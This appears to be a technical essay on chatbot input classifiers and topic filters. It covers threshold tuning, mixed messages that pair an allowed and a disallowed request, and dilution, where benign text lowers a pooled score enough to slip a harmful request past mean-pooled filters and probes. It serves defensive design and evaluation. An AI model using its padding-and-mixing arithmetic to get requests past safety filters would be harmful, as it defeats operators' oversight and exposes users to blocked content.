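# Why topic filters on chatbot inputs can miss a disallowed question placed beside an allowed one

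## What input classifiers and topic filters do

An input classifier is a program that checks each message a user sends to a chatbot and decides whether to pass it on to the chatbot's language model. Companies use classifiers because the models they rent or download can do far more than any one service needs. A bank wants its website assistant to explain fees, cards and transfers, but the model behind it can also write poems and debug code, and usually will if a customer asks. The bank can instruct the model to keep to banking, but many operators add a separate check that does not depend on the model following its instructions.

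When a customer types "What does a transfer to Canada cost?", the message goes first to the input classifier. If the classifier passes it, the message goes to the guarded model, the language model that the classifiers protect, and this model drafts a reply. Some services then run the reply through an output check, a second classifier that screens the answer before or while the customer receives it. If the customer asks for a poem about autumn instead, the input classifier should stop the message, and the service then sends back a stock sentence about what the assistant can help with.

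In OpenAI's *How to use guardrails*, a worked example for developers, the assistant may talk only about cats and dogs. A user who wants to talk about horses gets a fixed reply. A user who asks which dog breeds suit people who like cats passes the topic check and, in the first version of the example, receives a list of ten breeds. The second version adds an output check, in which a language model grades each answer from 1 to 5 on how much it recommends particular breeds, and the service withholds any answer that scores 3 or more. The same question still passes the topic check, but its answer now fails the output check.

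### From a message to a verdict

Most input classifiers are neural networks that turn a text into a single score, typically between 0 and 1. Developers train the network on examples labeled as allowed or disallowed, adjusting it until the disallowed examples score high and the rest score low. The operator picks a threshold *t*, and the service blocks a message *x* when its score *s*(*x*) is at least *t*.

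Suppose the bank's filter gives the transfer question a score of 0.04, the poem 0.96, and "Can you explain compound interest to my ten-year-old?" 0.55. A threshold of 0.5 blocks the parent's question. Raising it to 0.7 lets that question through, but also lets through off-topic messages that score between 0.5 and 0.7.

A filter can therefore go wrong in two directions. Its false-approval rate is the share of messages it should block but passes. Its false-block rate is the share of legitimate messages it blocks. (Research papers mostly call these the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate, a "positive" being a message that deserves blocking.) Some invented counts for one day at the bank:

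| | Filter passes | Filter blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate messages | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Messages it should block | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The filter approves 20 of the 100 disallowed messages, a false-approval rate of 20%, and blocks 45 of the 900 allowed ones, a false-block rate of 5%. It gets 935 of the 1,000 messages right, an accuracy of 93.5%, but a filter that passed everything would reach 90%.

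For this reason, researchers tend to report recall, precision and the F1 score instead. Recall is the share of messages that should be blocked that the filter does block, here 80%, which equals 100% minus the false-approval rate. Precision is the share of blocked messages that should have been blocked, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.71 here.

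Raising the threshold lowers the false-block rate but raises the false-approval rate, and no setting suits every service. OpenAI advises developers to build a labelled test set and choose a threshold based on the consequences of each kind of error. If a user might hijack the model and publish something dangerous, the developer would block inputs on slight suspicion. OpenAI accepts a few misses for the pet assistant because the worst outcome is that an owner gets a slightly unsuitable dog.

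### Subject and harm

A topic filter is an input classifier that checks whether a message is about what the service is for. A harm classifier checks whether a text asks for or contains harmful content, whatever its subject. People easily confuse the two because both lead to a refusal. On a bank's chatbot, even a flawless topic filter would pass a request for help emptying a stranger's account, because the request is about banking. A flawless harm classifier would block that request but pass a request for a poem, which is off topic but harmless.

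In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook AI Research placed two classifiers around a chatbot designed to talk about anything. Each classifier read both the user's messages and the bot's replies. The safety classifier was trained on insults and other offensive remarks. The topic classifier was trained on Reddit threads to recognise politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sexual content and dating, subjects on which a chatbot can do harm without using offensive language.

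The test set contains 1,811 examples from crowdworkers who were paid to discuss these subjects with each other. The safety classifier flagged only 9.61% of them, because detecting offensive language overlaps little with detecting topics. A polite conversation about religion contains nothing offensive, so the safety classifier is right not to flag it. The topic classifier found 88.5% of the politics examples and 70.8% of those on medical advice, but only 32.1% of those on sex and dating.

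The two classifiers also complemented each other. On a set of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, human judges found 55.0% of the replies acceptable with no filter, 73.3% with the topic classifier, 87.2% with the safety classifier and 92.2% with both. But the topic classifier interrupted ordinary conversations about three times as often as the safety classifier did, and users found the chatbot less engaging with the topic classifier alone. Xu and colleagues preferred the safety classifier for deployment. That seems right for a general chat companion, but the interruptions matter less for a bank's assistant, which doesn't need to discuss topics such as religion.

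Newer tools still have this gap. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports tests in which a generic blocklist, a list of the kinds of request to refuse, caught 87.2% of overt attacks but 14.5% of requests outside the service's domain.

### How developers build a topic filter

The simplest method turns "is this about our subject?" into a question about distance. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that a neural network computes for a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow. The cosine of the angle between two arrows *u* and *v*,

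cos θ = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

is close to 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. The assistant in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) uses this measure. It answers questions from a store of railway documents. When a question comes in, the system fetches passages from the store, computes the cosine between the question and each passage, and rejects the question if the average falls below 0.3. Here a high score means "on topic", so the system blocks below the threshold instead of above it.

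Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, compared this approach with a classifier they developed at the Government Technology Agency of Singapore (GovTech). Their classifier takes the user's message and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the guarded model about its job. It returns the probability that the message is off topic for that system prompt. Because the scope is part of the input, one classifier can serve a health-policy assistant and a legal summariser without retraining.

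The obstacle was data. A service that has not launched has no users, and so no off-topic messages to learn from. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o write them: more than two million pairs of system prompt and user message, half on topic and half off, with very short messages, long ones and messages in several languages mixed in. They then fine-tuned two small existing models, that is, trained them further, on examples from this collection. The first, a bi-encoder, computes an embedding of each text separately and then compares them. The second, a cross-encoder, reads both texts joined together, so that it can relate particular words in one to particular words in the other. On 17,201 pairs that the classifiers had not seen in training, the methods compared as follows:

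| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Nearest match among six labelled examples | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o under instructions to refuse off-topic requests | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o mini as a separate classifier, untrained for the task | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuned bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuned cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The cosine filter was nearly always right when it blocked something, but it missed 58% of what it should have blocked, partly because its threshold was a rule of thumb. Its scores ranked a random off-topic message and a random on-topic one correctly about 89% of the time, a measure that doesn't depend on any single threshold. GovTech has run the fine-tuned filter internally since September 2024, and its system owners typically set the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6.

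Chua and colleagues also report that their filter stops harmful requests. They paired harmful requests from public test collections with randomly drawn system prompts, and the bi-encoder blocked 99% of those from one collection, HarmBench. But a harmful request paired at random with the system prompt of, say, a health-policy assistant will nearly always be off topic too, so the filter can block it for that reason alone. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the filter blocks harmful requests that fit the service's own subject.

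A third way to build the filter needs no training. The operator describes the scope in plain words, and a general-purpose language model judges each message against the description. OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts*, a ready-made check for developers, uses this method. Its sample configuration is for an online shop's customer support and permits questions about order status, returns, shipping and products. It uses GPT-5 as the judge and sets a confidence threshold of 0.7. The check returns a verdict, a confidence, the threshold and the text it examined. The sample output pairs a confidence of 0.85 with the verdict "not flagged", even though the threshold is 0.7, so an operator would do well to find out what the confidence refers to before tuning the check. The check gives one verdict for the whole text, even if the customer asks about a fee and requests a poem in the same message.

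The same model wrote both the training messages and the test messages behind the 0.99 in the table. When Chua and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B to write the test set instead, recall fell to 0.94 for the cross-encoder and 0.90 for the bi-encoder, which is still high. Both test sets were synthetic, so neither shows how well these methods work on real customers, and the researchers warn that real use might differ significantly.

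In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) of JPMorgan Chase report a rare test on real traffic. Their off-topic filter guards a chatbot that answers questions about a cash-management product. They trained it on 250 real in-scope queries and 250 synthetic off-topic ones, then tested it on 200 real queries, 154 in scope and 46 out of scope. The best filter achieved a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.66, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5.2 working from a written prompt.

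Those scores are poor, and they look worse when compared with a filter that passes everything. Such a filter would be right on 77% of the 200 queries and have a macro F1 of 0.44, which is how the small model that Lakara and colleagues started from scored before training. Training raised its macro F1 because it caught some off-topic queries, but it also blocked some good ones, and its accuracy fell to 76%. The test is small and covers a single product, and another language model wrote the prompt for GPT-5.2, so a prompt written carefully by a person might have produced better results. Even so, anyone who plans a deployment around the 0.99 should first test the filter on a few hundred real messages.

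### What a 2026 harm classifier covers

Harm classifiers are now far more detailed than the one Facebook's researchers used. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents two, which the company Astroware AI released in July with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. They read only the user's message and return a verdict of safe or unsafe, the policy category that best explains the verdict, and a confidence score. Each label has its own threshold, so the developers can block messages about weapons of mass destruction on weaker evidence than messages about, say, legal advice.

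The verdict is based on a written rulebook, which the developers call a constitution. It has 46 policies, 29 for kinds of harm and 17 for ordinary harmless use, divided into 2,940 subcategories. The developers generated about 1.26 million messages from it, in 46 languages, and used about 1.23 million of them for training and the rest for evaluation and testing. For every harmful subcategory, they also wrote a benign counterpart on the same subject, with much of the same vocabulary, so that a classifier could not separate the two by subject. For example, a question about how arson is investigated would be the counterpart to a request for help committing it.

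The developers include direct requests, disguised requests, borderline questions and requests in other languages in the guard's scope. For inputs too long to process at once, they propose splitting the text into overlapping windows and flagging the whole input if any window looks unsafe, though mainly as a slower background check.

On seven public benchmarks, the smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, has an average F1 of 90.9, a false-block rate of 4.3% and a false-approval rate of 9.5%, which means it passes roughly one harmful message in ten. The developers reviewed a sample of the errors and concluded that most of the apparent misses were mistakes in the benchmarks' labels. They may be right, but they judged the cases against their own rulebook. For the larger model, with 4 billion parameters, the paper gives a false-block rate of 3.5% in the abstract and 4.7% in the results, so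 a buyer can't tell whether it blocks fewer legitimate users than the smaller model or slightly more.

*HaloGuard 1.0* is not a topic filter. Creative writing is one of its harmless categories, so it should let through a bank customer's request for a poem about autumn.

### Why operators screen the input

A service that can check a chatbot's answers may still have reasons to check the questions, and one reason is money. A large model writes its answer piece by piece and the operator pays for every piece, while a small classifier only has to read the message and return a label. The GovTech filter needs about 0.03 seconds per message on a modest graphics processor. Lakara and colleagues cite the delay and expense of using large models as judges as a reason to train small ones. A separate filter is also easier to change. When a bank launches a new product, it can update the filter without changing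 the model it guards.

The other reason to filter inputs is that refusing a message early means the user never sees a partial answer vanish from the screen. Early refusal matters more when the model can take actions as well as write text, because a message that reaches it may trigger a payment or a database query before anyone has read its reply.

Operators can give up some of these advantages for speed. OpenAI describes a common design in which the topic check and the guarded model start together, and the service discards the answer if the message fails the check. Customers with legitimate questions then hardly wait for the check. When OpenAI ran the question about horses, though, the guarded model had finished its answer before the service discarded it, so the operator paid for text that nobody read. Checking first avoids that expense, but the classifier must then decide from the message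 alone.

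## One message, two requests, one label

Suppose a customer of the bank writes, "What does a transfer to Canada cost? And could you write me a poem about autumn?" If the customer sent them separately, the topic filter should pass the fee question and block the request for a poem. But an input classifier can only pass or block a whole message, so here both requests get the same result.

A mixed message contains at least one allowed request and at least one disallowed request. Whether a filter handles it correctly depends on what the operator wants. An operator can run a filter for a long time without deciding, because the question doesn't arise while every message asks for only one thing.

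### Two rules that agree on simple messages

Suppose a message contains requests *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ, and let *a*(*r*ᵢ) be 1 if the service allows request *r*ᵢ and 0 if it doesn't. A filter could follow either of two rules. The presence test passes the message if at least one request is allowed, so the largest *a*(*r*ᵢ) is 1. The exclusion test passes the message only if every request is allowed, so the smallest *a*(*r*ᵢ) is 1.

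| The message asks for | Presence test | Exclusion test |
|---|---|---|
| a transfer fee | pass | pass |
| a poem | block | block |
| a transfer fee and a card limit | pass | pass |
| a poem and a soup recipe | block | block |
| a transfer fee and a poem | pass | block |

When a message contains one request, the largest and smallest values are the same, so the rules always give the same label. When it contains more than one, the rules give different labels exactly when the message mixes allowed and disallowed requests.

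Suppose a developer trains a filter on single requests. The presence test and the exclusion test both reproduce every label in the training data, so the data doesn't favour either rule. Testing on single requests can't distinguish them either, because two filters that each applied one of the rules perfectly would get the same score. If a share *m* of the test messages is mixed, the accuracies of the two rules differ by exactly *m*, since one rule gets all the mixed messages right and the other gets them all wrong. In a test of 200 messages of which 2% are mixed, the rules would differ on only four messages.

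The trained filter will still label the message about the fee and the poem. But the developer never specified which label that message should get, and a good test score is no evidence that the filter returns the one the bank would want.

The GovTech filter shows how easily a disallowed question can get through beside an allowed one. Chua and colleagues define an off-topic message as one that is "irrelevant to the domain or scope" in the system prompt, and they label each pair of system prompt and message 0 or 1. The edge cases they list for their training data do not include messages with two requests. Some of their generated messages may still mix allowed and disallowed requests, but they give no rule for labelling them. Read literally, the definition favours the presence test, because a message that asks about a transfer fee is relevant to banking even if it also asks for something else.

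*Persona Guardrail*, by engineers at Uber, starts from a similar definition. It divides all possible queries into two sets that do not overlap, those the assistant should process and those it should reject. The engineers also find and resolve overlapping entries in their allowlist and blocklist, so that every capability falls under one rule. This removes doubt about single requests, but a mixed message may still match an entry on each list.

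Unlike most developers, the Uber engineers ask whether a message with some legitimate intent should count as approved (which they call "allowlist-presence semantics") or as blocked. Their filter's measured error rates depend heavily on the answer.

### Three ways to put the question

When the filter is a language model following written instructions, the wording of those instructions may determine which rule it applies. If a message asks about a fee and also requests a poem, the model is likely to answer yes to "Is this about banking?", as the presence test would, and no to "Is this only about banking?", as the exclusion test would. If the model must instead choose one label from a list, its choice depends on which request it gives more weight.

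OpenAI's instructions for the pet assistant are of the first kind. The judge must answer according to whether "the topic" is allowed. The singular causes no problem in the worked example, where each of the three sample messages makes one request. But if a message asks about both dogs and horses, the judge has to decide which animal is the topic.

NVIDIA's *Topic Control*, the documentation for a ready-made topic filter, comes closer to the exclusion test. The operator writes a list of rules, for instance that the assistant gives no information on other companies' products, and the software adds an instruction to answer "off-topic" if "any of the above conditions are violated". One forbidden request should therefore be enough to block the message, but the model may not follow the instruction. The sample rules address a customer service agent ("Do not answer…"), and the model has to turn them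 into a judgement about what the customer wrote. It returns only on topic or off topic, so an operator would have to try some mixed messages to find out whether one forbidden request is enough.

The forced choice is clearest in a classifier for banking chatbots. Nasrabadi (2024), in *JurEE not Judges*, sorts messages into six classes: banking-related, off topic, harmful, system attack, complaint, and vulnerable. The vulnerable class covers customers who show signs of problems such as self-harm or financial abuse. To compare his classifier with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, he wrote a prompt that describes what each class may include and what it should exclude. In that prompt, every class excludes queries that could fall under another class.

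Read literally, the prompt leaves no class for the customer's message, because the fee question rules out the off-topic class and the poem rules out the banking-related one. A later version, which adds two examples of each class, calls for "only the most relevant label". A judge can follow that instruction, but nothing in the prompt indicates whether the fee or the poem is more relevant.

JurEE itself is a set of small neural classifiers that gives each class a score. In the evaluation, the class with the highest score wins:

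*c*\* = arg max *ŷ*(*c*), over the six classes *c*.

Suppose the filter scores the bank customer's message 0.55 for banking-related and 0.40 for off topic. The message passes. If the customer describes the poem at greater length and the scores swap, the filter blocks it. Because both versions contain the same two requests, the presence test would pass both and the exclusion test would block both, so the highest-score rule is not equivalent to either test.

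Nasrabadi also describes a simpler verdict, in scope or out of scope. The in-scope score is the banking score, and the out-of-scope score is the largest of the other five, not their sum. If the higher score decides the verdict, a message that scores 0.40 for banking, 0.30 for off topic and 0.30 for complaint would count as in scope, even though the two reasons to block total 0.60.

Nasrabadi describes JurEE as able to assign several classes at once, and an operator can set a separate threshold for each. A bank could block every message whose off-topic score reaches 0.3, which approximates the exclusion test, or pass every message whose banking score reaches 0.3, which approximates the presence test. The single label comes from the prompts and the evaluation rather than the design. On 2,175 test messages with one correct class each, JurEE reached an F1 of 0.92, against 0.59 for GPT-4o. That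 is good evidence that it can tell the classes apart, but the test did not cover messages that fit two classes.

Forcing the filter to choose one label can also do more damage than letting through a poem. A customer might ask how to open an account in her own name and mention that her husband takes her wages. If the filter labels her message "banking-related", she gets a routine answer and nobody notices the part about her wages. If it labels the message "vulnerable", the two-way version counts it as unsafe, and a service that blocks unsafe messages would turn her away. A bank would presumably want to know that both labels apply.

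### How a corpus loses its second label

Giving each message one label is common in intent detection, the task of matching what a user says to a list of things a system can do. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025) explicitly assume that every utterance has a single intent, which the system either supports or does not. This assumption didn't fit one of their two corpora, which consists of 29 conversations between groups of people and a receptionist robot in a hospital. Its creators had allowed an utterance to have no intent, one or several.

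The researchers edited the corpus by hand until each utterance had one label. They merged intents that often occurred together, grouped others, and marked rare or irrelevant ones as out of scope. This left eight supported intents and the out-of-scope label. They then prompt a language model to return one intent or a code for "unknown".

Merging intents makes sense for pairs that often occur together, but it doesn't scale well, since eight intents can form 28 pairs. It also doesn't cover the combination that matters for a topic filter, a supported request beside an unsupported one, unless the developer adds a label for "supported, plus something else". The Uber engineers' test collection has such a label, "mixed", alongside benign, adversarial and out-of-domain. The engineers built the mixed messages by attaching a disallowed request to an ordinary one.

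The other corpus in the study contains dialogue from television shows, sorted into 30 intents. On utterances with a supported intent, the best system chose the right one 42% of the time, and people did so only 64% of the time. Castillo-López and colleagues suspect that the number of intents and the overlap between them make the task hard. If so, some of the errors may come from accepting only one label when a second was also reasonable.

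*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) lists utterances with several intents among the open challenges in intent detection. But the networks in the paper process a sentence word by word and make one prediction from their final state, so they cannot output a second intent.

### What counts as a second request

Both tests depend on counting requests, which is harder than it looks in the table. A workable definition of a request is something the assistant could grant or refuse separately. This definition is somewhat harder to apply in the following cases.

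Under the definition above, a greeting is not a request. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues do count greetings as intents. In their example, someone says good morning, cancels a medical appointment and asks for a new one, which they count as three intents. That may suit a system that has to greet people back, but a topic filter that counted this way would treat every request with a greeting as a mixed message.

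ByteChef's *Topical Alignment*, the documentation for another vendor's topic filter, makes an exception for polite small talk that comes before a question within the assistant's scope. Its sample instructions for a cooking assistant include this exception. The instructions for a stricter billing assistant list five allowed topics and tell the judge to flag everything else, without mentioning small talk.

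The two tests also give different results for a message that contains no request, such as "Good morning". The presence test blocks it because it contains no allowed request, while the exclusion test passes it because it contains no disallowed one. Passing it is better, which slightly favours the exclusion test.

ByteChef also exempts tangential questions that "still touch the scope". This makes sense for a single question near the edge of the subject, but a message that asks about a fee and also requests a poem touches the scope too. A language model might well apply the exception to the whole message and allow it.

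Background detail causes a different problem. Suppose the customer writes, "My daughter has just moved to Toronto to study music, and her rent is due on the first. What does a transfer cost, and will it arrive in time?" Music and rent are unrelated to banking, but the customer isn't asking about them, and the bank needs the due date to answer. Both requests are allowed, so the message isn't mixed. A filter built on the question "Is this only about banking?" might still block it, because that question covers every subject the message mentions and the exclusion test applies only to what the customer requests. "Does the customer ask for anything other than help with banking?" is closer to that test.

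Requests can also depend on each other. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues mention a customer who wants to make a transfer but would like to know the balance first. Both requests are allowed, and only their order matters. A message is harder to handle when an allowed request depends on a disallowed one, as in "What do flights to Toronto cost in October, and do I have enough in my account for one?" This message is mixed, but the assistant can't drop the flight question and fully answer the rest. It could give the balance, but the customer asked whether it would cover a flight. If the customer asks for the transfer fee and then for a poem about it, the disallowed request depends on the allowed one, so the assistant can leave out the poem and still give the fee.

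"Explain the transfer fee in a limerick" looks similar but is a single request, because the limerick would have no subject without the fee, although the fee could be explained without the limerick. Neither test determines whether a bank's assistant should write limericks about fees, which is a question about its scope.

### Neighbouring problems

Disguised requests can look like mixed messages but call for a different remedy. In a disguised request, the sender words a disallowed request to look like an allowed one. A mixed message can get past a filter without any disguise. The request for the poem is in plain words, and a filter that read only that sentence would block it. Splitting a message into its parts can therefore help with mixed messages, but it does little about disguised requests.

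An attempt to override the system is an instruction about how the assistant should behave, whereas the poem is something the customer wants. OpenAI lists topic checks separately from checks for such attempts, and ByteChef recommends running both. If someone tells an assistant to disregard its scope and then asks about programming, the topic filter should catch the question and the other check should catch the instruction. The categories overlap in practice. Some of the mixed messages in the Uber collection pair a valid booking with a hostile instruction to send data to an outsider.

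A person can also spread one disallowed task over several messages that each look harmless, whereas a single mixed message contains everything the filter needs to detect the disallowed request.

The remaining lookalike is an allowed question that mentions a sensitive subject. A customer who asks the bank to block card payments to gambling sites makes one allowed request, and rejecting it is an ordinary false block. OpenAI warns of such over-refusals, in which a guardrail rejects an innocent message because it resembles an attack. An operator who responds to mixed messages by blocking any text that contains a suspicious word will cause more over-refusals.

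### Refusing the whole message or answering part of it

One argument for refusing the whole message is that an input classifier cannot pass only part of it. If the classifier lets the message through, the guarded model receives the request for a poem along with the fee question, and the operator must rely on the model to answer the fee question and decline the poem. Avoiding that reliance is a main reason for having a separate filter.

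A service could split the message first and pass on only the allowed part, but splitting can go wrong. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues describe a person who tells a smart home to turn off the lights that are on and turn on the lights that are off. A program that separates the commands and carries them out in order will turn everything off and then everything on, when the person wanted each light to change. A bank has good reason to worry about such mistakes when it moves money.

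Refusal is also safer when the disallowed part is hostile. If a message contains a valid booking and an instruction to send private data to a stranger, the instruction casts doubt on the booking too. *Persona Guardrail* describes blocking the whole message as consistent with a strict boundary that rejects anything with a disallowed component. This describes the policy more than it justifies it, and the engineers arrive at it after observing that their filter already blocks most mixed messages. Still, the policy is easy to defend for an assistant that can act on other people's data.

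Refusing the whole message leaves the customer's legitimate question about a fee unanswered, just as a false block would. The standard refusal makes this worse because it is confusing. Someone who asked OpenAI's pet assistant about a dog and a horse would be baffled to get only its fixed reply about sticking to cats and dogs.

If the choice depended only on the harm from each mistake, the bank should probably let the fee question and the poem request through. An unwanted poem uses a little computing time, while a refusal annoys a paying customer. But a topic filter can't separate a poem from a request for medical advice, because it labels both "off topic". Chua and colleagues name unintended medical or legal advice as one of the risks of off-topic use. An operator with only that label must set one rule for the whole category, and will tend to base it on the worst requests.

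The exclusion test is the only sensible rule for a harm classifier, because a harmless question doesn't make the harmful request beside it any less harmful. I expect many banks to choose it for topic filters too, if only because it doesn't require them to trust the guarded model or a program that splits messages. They can soften the refusal by saying, "I can't write poems, but if you send your question about the transfer fee again on its own, I can answer it." But to say this, the service has to know which part of the message caused the block, and a filter that returns one label for the whole message doesn't provide that information.

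## How allowed text changes a classifier's score

Suppose an operator uses the exclusion test, so that one disallowed request is enough to block a message. The filter may still pass the customer's fee question and poem, because most classifiers give the whole message a single score, and the allowed text lowers that score. Researchers call this effect dilution. A classifier that would catch the disallowed passage on its own can miss it among harmless text, even when the passage is undisguised and the rule is clear.

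### Three ways to pool scores

Classifiers process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at some point they have to combine what they have computed for many tokens into one number. Engineers call this step pooling. It is easiest to follow in a classifier that divides a message into *n* parts, such as sentences, and gives each part a score *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1, where a high score means "disallowed". The classifier can then take the mean of the scores,

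*S* = (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*,

or their maximum,

*S* = max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ),

or a score-weighted mean, in which parts with higher scores count for more:

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ, where *w*ᵢ = exp(β*s*ᵢ) / (exp(β*s*₁) + … + exp(β*s*ₙ)).

The weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1, and β sets how much extra weight higher scores get. When β = 0, every part counts equally, so the result is the mean. As β grows, the result approaches the maximum.

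In this example, a message has one disallowed part that scores 0.95 and several allowed parts that score 0.05 each. The threshold is 0.5, and the last column uses β = 5.

| Allowed parts | Mean | Maximum | Score-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 19 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

With one allowed part, the mean score equals the threshold and the filter still blocks the message. With two, the mean drops to 0.35 and the message passes, although the disallowed part still scores 0.95.

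With a lower threshold, it takes more allowed text to get a disallowed question past the filter, but it can still be done. If the disallowed part scores *d*, each allowed part scores *a* and the threshold is *t*, the mean is high enough to block the message when there are at most (*d* − *t*) / (*t* − *a*) allowed parts. That limit is 1 in the example. A threshold of 0.2 raises it to 5, but the filter then also blocks every legitimate message that scores between 0.2 and 0.5.

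The score-weighted mean stays above the threshold with many more allowed parts, up to 90 in the example. A larger β raises that limit exponentially, but no finite β removes it.

Of the three rules, only the maximum matches the exclusion test. If the scores of the parts are right, it blocks a message exactly when some part is disallowed. The mean matches neither test because its result depends on how much allowed text surrounds the disallowed request, which operators are unlikely to want.

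In a filter that compares embeddings, allowed text can dilute a disallowed request even if the filter doesn't score parts of the message separately. Suppose a message's embedding is the average of its requests' embeddings, which are all equally long, and that unrelated requests are at right angles to each other. A message with one allowed and one disallowed request then has a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the service's subject. With *m* unrelated disallowed requests, the cosine is 1/√(*m* + 1). If the filter required a cosine of at least 0.3, the value that the railway assistant uses for its average, a message with one allowed request and ten unrelated disallowed ones would pass. Real embeddings don't follow this formula exactly, because networks mix the parts of a text before averaging and unrelated texts are rarely at exact right angles. Still, a cosine well above the cut-off is weak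 evidence that the whole message is on topic.

Spam filters had the same problem in the 2000s, when Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* studied spam padded with words typical of legitimate email. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) cites a finding that adding a fairly small number of such words could let about 50% of blocked spam through. However, Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) notes that adding random or common words did not work against one standard type of filter.

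### What the maximum costs

If the maximum isn't subject to dilution, one might ask why anyone uses another rule. The trouble is that every part of a legitimate message gets its own chance to cause a false alarm. If each part has a 1% chance and the parts are independent, a legitimate message of 20 parts gets through only if all 20 escape, and the filter blocks it with probability

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

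The 18% figure assumes that false alarms are independent. Real messages will break this assumption because one person writes all the parts, usually about related things. The filter would block only 1% of such messages if false alarms always came together and 20% if they never did, so 18% is close to the worst case.

The operator can compensate by raising the threshold for each part. Keeping the false-block rate for 20-part messages at 1% requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per part, or one in 2,000. A threshold that high will miss more disallowed parts, including those that arrive alone.

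Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They used probes, small classifiers that take as input a guarded model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt. Probes add little computation because the guarded model computes these numbers anyway. The probes in this study were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and they differed mainly in how they combined the values for individual tokens.

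The researchers trained nearly all the probes on short prompts only, then tested them on short attacks, on long prompts that combined a harmful request with a lot of computer code, and on harmless long prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The attention-weighted mean in the table is similar to the score-weighted mean, but the probe learns each token's weight and value separately.

| How the probe pools | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
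|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention-weighted mean, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Maximum, in a probe trained with attention weights | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum, in a probe trained with the maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest attention-weighted mean of any ten tokens in a row | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

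The probe that takes the mean does fairly well on short attacks but misses nearly all long ones. The probe that takes the maximum catches nearly all long attacks but also flags between 8% and 44% of harmless prompts. These false alarms are unsurprising in prompts of 900,000 tokens, because even a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per token would flag 59% of harmless prompts if the tokens were independent.

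The last row is a compromise between the two. The probe averages over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average, so one odd token counts for less and the rest of the prompt cannot lower a harmful passage's score. It caught 97% of the long attacks without being trained on any long prompts. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

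Weighting alone doesn't prevent dilution. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the probe that used an attention-weighted mean missed 88% of the long attacks and flagged none of the harmless long prompts. They say they switched to the maximum because attention weights cause too many false alarms on long inputs, but these results suggest that the problem was missed attacks.

### A failed threshold or failed features

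A classifier that misses a diluted request may have failed to detect the harmful content at all, or it may have detected it but given a score that fell below the threshold. The results for Gemini don't show which happened, because Kramár and colleagues chose the probes' thresholds on short prompts. The long attacks may still have scored higher than the harmless long prompts, in which case a threshold chosen on long prompts could have separated them.

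Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, examined a case in which the threshold caused the failure. Their detector is also a probe, and it gives each prompt one score, which can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. They trained it on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, including versions of both in the same wrapper text, so that it had to respond to the request and not to the wrapper.

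In an appendix on dilution, a harmful prompt's score falls from 7.86 to −3.8 as harmless text accumulates, which takes it below the threshold. Harmless text alone scores around −23.69, so the diluted prompt still scores almost 20 points higher than harmless text and is closer to its original score. The features that the detector relies on are still present, and the prompt is missed only because the threshold is too high.

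Bosco and Srinivasan tried two remedies, and both restored detection in their tests. The first, recalibration, sets a new threshold between the scores of the diluted prompts and those of the harmless ones. The second, harm-weighted pooling, gives more weight to the parts of a prompt that look more harmful, as the score-weighted mean does.

The 20-point gap tends to hide the limits of recalibration. If the score behaved like a plain average of 7.86 and −23.69, a prompt would score −3.8 with about 37% harmless text and −20.5 with 90%. A new threshold of −14 would work up to about 69% harmless text and then fail again. The detector evidently does better than a plain average, because on Falcon-Mamba, one of the models in the study, it still fired when 256 harmless sentences were appended to a harmful request. An operator should still recalibrate on messages with as much allowed text as real users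 write.

The other limit is that the figure of −23.69 describes harmless text that bears little resemblance to a harmful request, while most of a filter's false blocks are messages that do resemble one. In another test in the same paper, the detector wrongly blocked 21% of harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals. The new threshold would also block any harmless message that scores between it and the old one, and we can't tell from the size of the gap how many such messages there are.

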